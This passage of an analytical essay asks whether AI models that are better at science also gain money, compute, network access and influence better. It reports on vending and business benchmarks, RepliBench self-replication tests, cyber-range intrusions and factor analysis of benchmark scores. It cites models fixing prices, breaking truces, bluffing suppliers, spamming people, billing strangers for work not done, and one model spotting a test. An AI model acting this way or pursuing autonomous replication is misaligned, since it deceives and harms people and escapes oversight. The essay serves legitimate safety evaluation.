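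Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 made less than the older Opus 4.7, however much reasoning the testers allowed it. Its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422. Among the Grok models from Elon Musk's AI company, the newer one did earn more. Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, and it recognised that it was being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account that the model recalled details of the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales fall as the price rises). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed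 orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The score understates what the model could do in a real shop if suspicion made it timid, but not if it is simply a poor negotiator, and the ranking alone can't show which explanation is right.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade, and make agreements by email, but each is scored on its own balance. In four games among three new models, Andon Labs found that all three earned less on average than when they played alone. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094, and Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

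A model can deal with rivals often and still do poorly. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. It was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 still finished last of three.

Cheating doesn't seem to explain the best scores either. GPT-6 Astra holds the record, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in an earlier set of Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, paid customers $8.54 in refunds and lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid $655.

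Vending-Bench 2 leaves out much of what makes business hard. The model starts with a legal company, an address, an email account and a machine, so it never has to prove who it is. It faces no prosecution for price-fixing. The simulated year passes as fast as the model can act, so the model sees the result of a bad price within minutes. A high score shows that a model can plan, keep records and bargain over thousands of steps, but it is weaker evidence that the model could make money dealing with strangers in a real market.

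### Real shops and real customers

Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, and customers mostly outwitted them. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. By August 2025 the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

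*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, which had earlier sold tungsten cubes at a loss. Newer models ran this phase, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent, Claudius, software for keeping track of customers, a browser for comparing suppliers, and access to what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to research both price and delivery time before quoting either. Claudius's prices went up, its delivery estimates got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London.

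Anthropic thinks the procedures were among the changes that helped most, and it had not trained the models to run a shop. So part of the improvement came from the scaffold, and anyone who wanted an agent to make money could write a similar scaffold. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

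Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Futurism recounts that in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters were trying to break the system, an agent that began with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

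Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as friends. If so, the shops' results reflect the models' propensities as well as their abilities, and training a model to bargain harder might quickly improve them. The customers also made the job harder than running a normal shop, because they tried to buy gold below the market price. But humans made it easier by delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and approving every purchase.

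More recent models have tried to start businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the bills at once. Most of the agents chose to stay idle for most of their time, and one was idle for more than 40 hours without a break.

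Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench gave its models more resources, but all fifteen businesses lost money. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and the ability to start more agents. The rules banned unsolicited emails and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91, mostly from energy reports for building permits and printed funeral programmes.

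Fable 5.2 found something people would buy, but it spent more on advertising than it made in sales. Its funeral business had the highest revenue of any in the test, $338, and also the largest loss, $503. All twelve sales in the test came through Google advertisements. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. That gap is smaller than the one in Vending-Bench 2, but a three-day-old business has no reputation, and few human founders would be in profit by then either. In a slower experiment, an AI-run shop had no customers and was also losing money fast, according to a report relayed in September by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

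### Doing work that people pay for

A model can also earn money by doing jobs for others, which avoids many of the problems of running a shop. The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the index's projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model. Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%. No test of running a business has shown a similar jump.

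Freelancers have to deliver every project they take on, so completing forty per cent is less impressive than it sounds. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The index also doesn't cover finding clients, agreeing a price, proving one's identity or getting paid, all of which freelancers have to do. A model could probably earn a fair amount now if an honest human partner handled those steps, but on its own it would face the problems that Qwen 3.8 failed to overcome.

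### Computing power and self-sufficiency

*RepliBench* (Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether a model could replicate autonomously, which it divides into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families. That fell to 9 families on the hardest version of each task.

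The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of a weakly protected system. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require, and to set up copies of themselves that would survive for long. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving quickly.

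Those results are more than a year and a half old, and nothing public since then covers the whole chain in the same way. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during security tests. That estimate reflects both what models can do and what they tend to do, so it can't replace a new score on RepliBench.

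In RepliBench, identity checks were a problem of ability, but the business tests show that by December 2026 willingness mattered too. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, while Fable 5.2 refused to, on the ground that it would be a false statement about identity. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of its business, and asked for human help 21 times. However, a form that asks for a date of birth is a much weaker barrier than a bank's passport check, which none of the three models had to pass because Andon Labs had already opened the bank accounts.

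Self-sufficiency also requires a model to earn more than it costs to run. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra makes about $15,000 of profit in a simulated year before subtracting $810 in fees, and GPT-6 Sol earns nearly as much with $104 in fees. But the seven models that Bottleneck Labs tested in the real world used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing. An escaped model would pay for hardware instead of a developer's fees, so its costs would differ, but it would still have to cover them. Stealing computing power would remove that need, which makes skill at gaining access more important than skill at business.

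### Access to computer systems

Models have advanced furthest in gaining access. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is an artificial network built for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company's hardened network, and the Institute did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never compromised it.

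The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intrusion and cut it off. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the Institute had intended, so it is hard to know how they would have done without the extra access. Still, the change is large. No model had beaten the Institute's small and weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, almost certainly less than a professional security tester would charge for a day.

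Narrower tests give similar results. OpenAI measured how often its models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. The flaws were old enough that the model might have read about them in training, so OpenAI also built a version from flaws at most three months old.

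Anthropic's models have also improved on CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 that Anthropic offers to approved security and biomedical researchers, scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Each company's scores on this benchmark are based on different tasks, so these results can show Anthropic's progress but not how its models compare with other companies' models.

All these tests end once the model has broken in. They don't measure whether it could stay there unnoticed, or turn what it found into money or servers. They also measure only technical access, but many real intrusions begin when someone persuades an employee to hand over a password, which depends on influence.

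### Influence over people

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have run the largest experiments on AI persuasion. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) describes an experiment with about 26,000 people, in which 24 models wrote short messages about ten US political issues. The biggest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

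*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested persuasion in conversations, which give a model more to work with than a single message. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers recorded their opinions before and after. Larger models persuaded people more, but training a model specifically to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51%, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by as much as 27%. Adapting the argument to the individual helped less.

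The most effective training method used a second model to choose, from several draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These results fit Ngo's view better than Yudkowsky's, because larger models were somewhat better at influencing people, but training models for that skill helped more. The evidence is limited because the models were much less capable than today's, and a larger model is not necessarily a better scientist. The most effective strategy was also to give people information. A model that knows more science has more facts to give, so this kind of persuasion may be hard to separate from scientific ability.

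The experiments leave out most of what is involved in influencing people for gain. The participants had agreed to talk, nobody argued the other side, and participants risked nothing by changing a survey answer. Getting someone to hand over money or a password is harder and usually takes trust built over time.

Business tests give newer but rougher evidence. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 asked one supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier, which could not check this with other suppliers, matched them. With real customers, Fable 5.2 converted 1.7% of clicks, less than half the usual human rate, although the product and the advertisement affect that number as much as the words on the website do. In the office shops, the humans influenced the models more than the models influenced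 them.

### Uneven progress

The four abilities have not advanced at the same pace. Models went from beating a small, poorly defended network to beating the Institute's hardest one within eight months. The share of freelance projects that the best agent completes acceptably rose sixteenfold in about a year. The record in the vending simulation nearly tripled over ten months but is still a quarter of the estimated human result. Models lose money when they try to run real businesses alone. No series of scores for influence or self-replication runs up to the present.

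A model can also be excellent at gaining one kind of resource and mediocre at gaining another. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest in computer security of any models it had released, and Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests. But Fable 5.1 earned less than half as much as Opus 5 in the vending simulation. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, but GPT-6 Astra leads in the vending simulation, where Fable 5.2 came twelfth. Some of these differences may be due to chance or to Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was in a test.

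A likely reason is the kind of feedback each skill gets in training. Breaking into a practice network happens entirely on computers, so the model can try thousands of times and a program can check whether it succeeded. Selling to strangers is slow, and when a business fails, it is rarely clear which decision was wrong. Ngo expected such slow feedback to hold back real-world skills, and the results so far match his expectation for business.

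The evidence on access is less reassuring, and access is also the kind of resource acquisition closest to scientific ability. A model that can't run a profitable shop might still get resources by breaking into other people's computers.

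## Do models that are better at science also gain resources better?

If Yudkowsky was right that the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms, the models with the best science scores should usually be the best at gaining resources. On Ngo's view, the correlation should be weaker and depend on what each developer trained its models to do. Testers have run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, so anyone can check how strongly the scores correlate.

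Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on nearly all others, including tests of paid work. But tests of paid work measure how well a model does an assigned job, not how well it gains money or access. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, where a model has to make money, some of the models that are best at science have done badly.

### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they show no tendency to move together. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations, one for each pair. *Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain them all. Psychologists invented it to study people. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor lies behind people's results on many mental tests.

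With one factor, the equation is

z = λf + ε

Here z is a model's score on a benchmark, in standard deviations above or below the average, and f is the model's level on the hidden factor. The *loading* λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and ε is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. If a chemistry test has a loading of 0.9 and a business test has a loading of 0.8, they correlate at 0.72, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help in business. With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each factor.

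Adding factors always improves the fit, because some of them will fit noise. *Parallel analysis* guards against keeping those factors by running the same calculation on random data sets. Researchers keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the matching factor does in 95% of the random data sets.

A factor is a pattern in the scores of many models, and it need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. A general factor could come from a skill that many tasks require, such as planning, or from developers improving many abilities at once.

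### Twelve benchmarks and one large factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many developers' models through the same tests. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on tasks from paid professions. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test multi-step work with tools. The other eight benchmarks include tests of graduate-level science, research physics, scientific programming and following instructions.

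Zhu tested every hypothesis on the 96 of 421 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The correlations between all 66 pairs of benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with each other.

The largest pattern in the scores accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second largest accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. A single factor by definition accounts for all of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share, so Zhu fitted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

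Before the analysis, Zhu set a criterion for deciding whether the four economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. After an adjustment for models' release dates, parallel analysis had to keep a factor on which all four loaded at least 0.40 and higher than on any other factor. Parallel analysis kept only the general factor, so the economic benchmarks did not meet the criterion.

They did separate when Zhu fitted three factors to the date-adjusted scores, although the rule did not support using three. The factor names below follow Zhu's descriptions. A loading can slightly exceed 1 when factors correlate, as these do.

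| Benchmark | Work factor | Academic factor | Physics factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command line) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| τ³-Banking (banking tasks) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (tasks with tools) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
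| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

In this table, the graduate science and physics tests have almost no loading on the work factor, which is some evidence for separation. But the work and physics factors correlate at 0.67, and the loadings are uncertain. The 95% interval for τ²-Bench's loading runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The work factor also reflects more than work, since a general knowledge test that penalises made-up answers loads on it at 0.69. The number of factors depends heavily on the method. Zhu cites one earlier analysis that found three and another, with a more generous rule, that found eight.

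Zhu then hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Their average explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would produce. Three factors did better than the average with the two linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain more structure than one number captures, but that the economic ones aren't distinct from the rest, because three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks.

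This test doesn't show how well science predicts economic performance, because when Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the eleven predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been more informative, but Zhu notes that the paper did not do this.

All four economic benchmarks are also only proxies for resource acquisition. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out finding clients and agreeing on a price. Terminal-Bench is closer to one kind of acquisition, because breaking into computers partly depends on command-line skill. A model with high scores on all four would probably make a good employee, but the scores are weaker evidence that it would be good at trading or theft.

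### What a correlation of 0.79 means

Suppose that science and business scores correlate at 0.79. Zhu's figure is an average over all pairs of benchmarks and concerns the order in which they rank models, so this is only an illustration. If S is a model's science score in standard deviations from the average, the best guess for its business score B is

B = 0.79 × S

A model two standard deviations above average in science should therefore be about 1.58 standard deviations above average in business. Actual scores vary around that prediction with a spread of √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.61 standard deviations. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of such models will be between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average in business, and only about one in 200 will be below average.

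The same correlation is much less useful for comparing two models with similar scientific ability. If one model is half a standard deviation ahead in science, the best guess is that it is 0.4 standard deviations ahead in business. But each model's business ability can differ from its prediction, so the actual gap varies around that guess with a standard deviation of 0.87. Even with a correlation this strong, the model that is better at science will be better at business only about 68% of the time.

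Epoch AI found similar correlations in its collection of benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### How release dates inflate the link

Epoch AI warns that correlations like these partly reflect when developers released the models. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so scores on any two tests will correlate strongly across models from such a long period.

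Release date alone can produce a correlation between abilities that have nothing else in common. Suppose science and business scores each correlate with release date at 0.7, and among models released on the same day they are unrelated. Over all models, they will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. To find the link among models of the same age, statisticians use the partial correlation:

r′ = (r − d₁d₂) / √((1 − d₁²)(1 − d₂²))

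Here r is the ordinary correlation, and d₁ and d₂ are the correlations of each score with the date. With r = 0.79 and both d₁ and d₂ at 0.7, r′ is about 0.59. A model that is two standard deviations better at science than other models of its age should then be only about 1.2 standard deviations better at business, with a standard deviation of 0.81 around that estimate.

The value of 0.7 is realistic, because Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, but it was 24 points when Zhu counted each model only once. In an analysis of freely available models by Ryan Kearns, which Zhu cites, adjusting for model size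 similarly lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

The adjusted correlation may understate how closely the two abilities go together, although the unadjusted one probably overstates it. Newer models have better data and training methods. If those improved a single underlying ability that both science and business depend on, removing the effect of date also removes part of the real link.

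### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, and that score fits the data well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation left over. It uses principal component analysis, which, unlike factor analysis, doesn't separate variation shared across tests from variation specific to one test. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively.

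The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and bad at vision and the hardest mathematics problems. A colleague of the article's author immediately recognised the pattern as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

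Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports part of this. It compares Claude models' scores in each field with their overall index. The models have scored above their index in software engineering through most generations. They have scored below it in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their index.

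Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a large general factor and much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the training.

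Yudkowsky describes something like the deep world, where a developer couldn't make a model great at science without also making it great at trading. In the contingent world, the developer could avoid this by not training the model to trade. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Most real cases probably lie between the two, with some skills shared and others trained separately.

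Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training included.

### Is science itself one ability?

A fair test of whether business skill is separate from science should also measure how closely the sciences go together. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, from mathematics to the humanities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. It also simulated models with only one ability, to estimate how much the subjects would appear to differ by chance.

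A question's subject explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, only slightly more than the 3.1% expected by chance. In the team's simulations, this measure usually detected separate abilities if the correlation between them was 0.8 or less. So the exam seems to measure mostly one ability.

Another of their measures suggests, by contrast, that the subjects draw on more than one ability. They ranked the models in each subject and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.43, whereas a single ability would have given about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the simulations with one ability produced a median as low as 0.43, but that median is typical when abilities correlate at 0.5 or 0.6. Sharma and colleagues still conclude that the subjects don't behave as separate abilities, although a model's rank shifts somewhat between subjects. The evidence on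 the natural sciences is limited, because there were only 22 chemistry questions and 26 physics questions.

This suggests a fairer standard for separation. To count as a separate ability, business skill should correlate with the sciences less than they correlate with each other, but the correlation doesn't have to be zero. Zhu's economic benchmarks barely meet that standard, because they correlate with the academic tests almost as well as with one another.

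### A better scientist that ran a worse business

In May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 as an upgrade to Opus 4.7. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better on nearly every test but much worse on Vending-Bench 2. This is a *dissociation*, a case where two abilities don't change together.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 46.9% | 49.8% |
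| GPQA Diamond | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| US mathematical olympiad, 2026 | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Organic chemistry | 77.2% | 86.2% |
| Biology puzzles that human experts failed to solve | 24.7% | 40.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA rating) | 1753 | 1890 |
| Vending-Bench 2, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Vending-Bench 2, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

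The only science score to fall was GPQA Diamond, which dropped by about one question out of 198. The gains in chemistry and biology are much larger.

Opus 4.8 also improved at professional work. It leads by 137 points on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which means that judges should prefer its work about 69% of the time. Anyone who used GDPval to judge which of the two models is better at making money would have picked the wrong one. This is a serious problem for treating Zhu's economic benchmarks as measures of resource acquisition.

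One possible explanation is memory. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary, which loses detail. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at maximum effort as at high effort, which more than doubled the number of summaries. It earned nearly twice as much at high effort as at maximum effort.

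But memory can explain only part of the gap. At high effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort and still earned $5,150 less, so lowering the effort closed only about a third of the original $7,945 gap. Opus 4.8 also wasn't worse at handling long texts in general. It scored 68.1% on a test that hides a large network of links in a very long text, while Opus 4.7 scored 40.3%.

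Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. If that run was one of five in the average, that payment alone lowered the average by about $1,800. Opus 4.8 also negotiated poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got. It made other mistakes unrelated to being cheated, such as often leaving the machine mostly empty and, when competing with other models, refusing to cut the price of a Coke even after sales had stopped.

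Anthropic attributes much of this to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which behaved better but fell for more scams and struck worse deals. The change in training probably made Opus 4.8 more gullible, so the two are part of the same explanation.

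Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent. Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the missing training explains this too. If he is right, Opus 4.8 lost a general skill at dealing with people who want to exploit it, which affected more than the vending business.

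If Opus 4.8 was able to drive a hard bargain but unwilling to bluff, its better conduct might have directly cost it money. That would be a change in propensity, not ability. It may account for some of the higher prices, but honesty doesn't explain paying a fraudulent wholesaler. Opus 4.8 wasn't too gentle for business either, since it joined price-fixing agreements and threatened rivals with price wars. GPT-6 Astra's record shows that high earnings don't require lying, and Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5, which made $7,524, also quoted real prices to its suppliers. Bad conduct doesn't guarantee a profit either. In a set of simulations at Andon Labs, Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, yet Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2.

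The missing training therefore best explains most of the gap, with lost memory widening it at maximum effort. That favours the contingent view. Opus 4.8 was more capable than its predecessor at almost everything Anthropic measured, but its general improvement did not make up for the missing business training. The comparison comes close to the test Epoch AI wanted because, unlike in most cases, outsiders know that the developer removed the relevant training.

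This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and has not published results for an Opus 4.8 that differed only in having the business training. The separation is also only partial, since Opus 4.8 still turned $500 into nearly twelve times as much at high effort. Anthropic said it was already working on training that would restore the business skill without the dishonesty, so commercial demand may soon close a gap like this even where scientific work doesn't require business skill.

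### Science scores beside bank balances

Published figures from mid-2026 allow only a rough comparison. A proper one would need many models with both a science score and a Vending-Bench balance, measured at the same settings. The balances used here come from Andon Labs and Anthropic, and the exam scores come from Anthropic and R&D World (2026).

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Vending-Bench 2 |
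|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | $2,992 to $5,787 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 59% | less than Opus 4.7 |

The figure for Fable 5 is the score of Mythos 5, a closely related model. Fable 5 was also near the top of the general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results, reported that it scored 160.9, overtaking GPT-5.5 Pro's 158.9. By either measure, Fable 5 was a stronger model than Opus 4.7, but it was worse at running a shop.

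Four models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and three of them come from one developer. All four are also close to the frontier, so their general ability varies little. Differences in training and luck therefore matter relatively more, which would make the correlation lower than across all models even if nothing else changed. Sharma and colleagues also caution that the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam distinguishes poorly between the strongest models.

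Over a longer period, scores for science and for gaining resources do rise together. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record balances in Vending-Bench 2 and found that release date explains 95% of their variation. Any science benchmark that improved steadily over the same months would correlate strongly with those records. But because the line includes only records, it leaves out Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and every other new model that earned less than an older one. Those models are the most relevant to whether the two abilities can be separated.

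### What a correlation leaves open

Nearly every model in these data is a general assistant that its developer wanted to be good at as many things as possible. None of the developers was trying to build a model that was excellent at science but unable to run a business. A strong correlation among such models therefore can't show what would happen if a developer chose to leave an ability out. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Adding a few dozen systems like that to a leaderboard would weaken the general factor without changing the models already on it.

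The correlation still helps predict what developers will produce if nobody tries to separate the abilities. A new model that is far ahead of older ones in science will very probably be ahead of them at paid work too, and governments and companies should assume so until they have tested it. But a science score is a poor guide to which of two leading models released in the same month would make more money.

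Correlations also reflect how models rank against each other, not how capable they are. Two abilities could be uncorrelated among the leading models even if every one of those models was good enough at both to be dangerous. If the worry is that an AI system could pay for its own servers, a model that ranks low among very capable models may still earn enough to do so.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no test of running a business, replicating onto new machines, breaking into a defended network or persuading people. Testing a few dozen models of similar age on those tasks and on a range of science tests would show whether resource acquisition forms a separate factor. But only a training experiment can show whether learning chemistry makes a model a better trader.

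## Does training on mathematics, code or science improve resource acquisition?

The models on a leaderboard differ in size, data, age and purpose all at once, but a training experiment changes only one thing. In the ideal one, researchers would take two identical copies of a model, train one of them only on science, and then test both on gaining resources. If A is the score on that test, the effect of the science training is

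effect = A(science-trained copy) − A(control copy)

Yudkowsky would expect a clear rise in a strong enough model, and Ngo little change.

The control copy should get a similar amount of training on something unrelated. A *base model*, one fresh from pretraining, often fails a test only because it rambles or ignores the required format, and almost any further training fixes this. Without that control, researchers may attribute an improvement to science training when training on poetry would also have produced it. The test also has to leave scores room to rise or fall, and the researchers should repeat the training several times to rule out luck.

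The closest existing experiments each meet some of these conditions. They mostly train models on mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. They then test the models on planning, shopping or office work, rather than measuring the money, servers or passwords the models gain.

### From mathematics to other reasoning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. They trained the other two with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The examples were correct solutions from a larger model, with long chains of reasoning for one copy and short solutions for the other.

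| Test (score in %) | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
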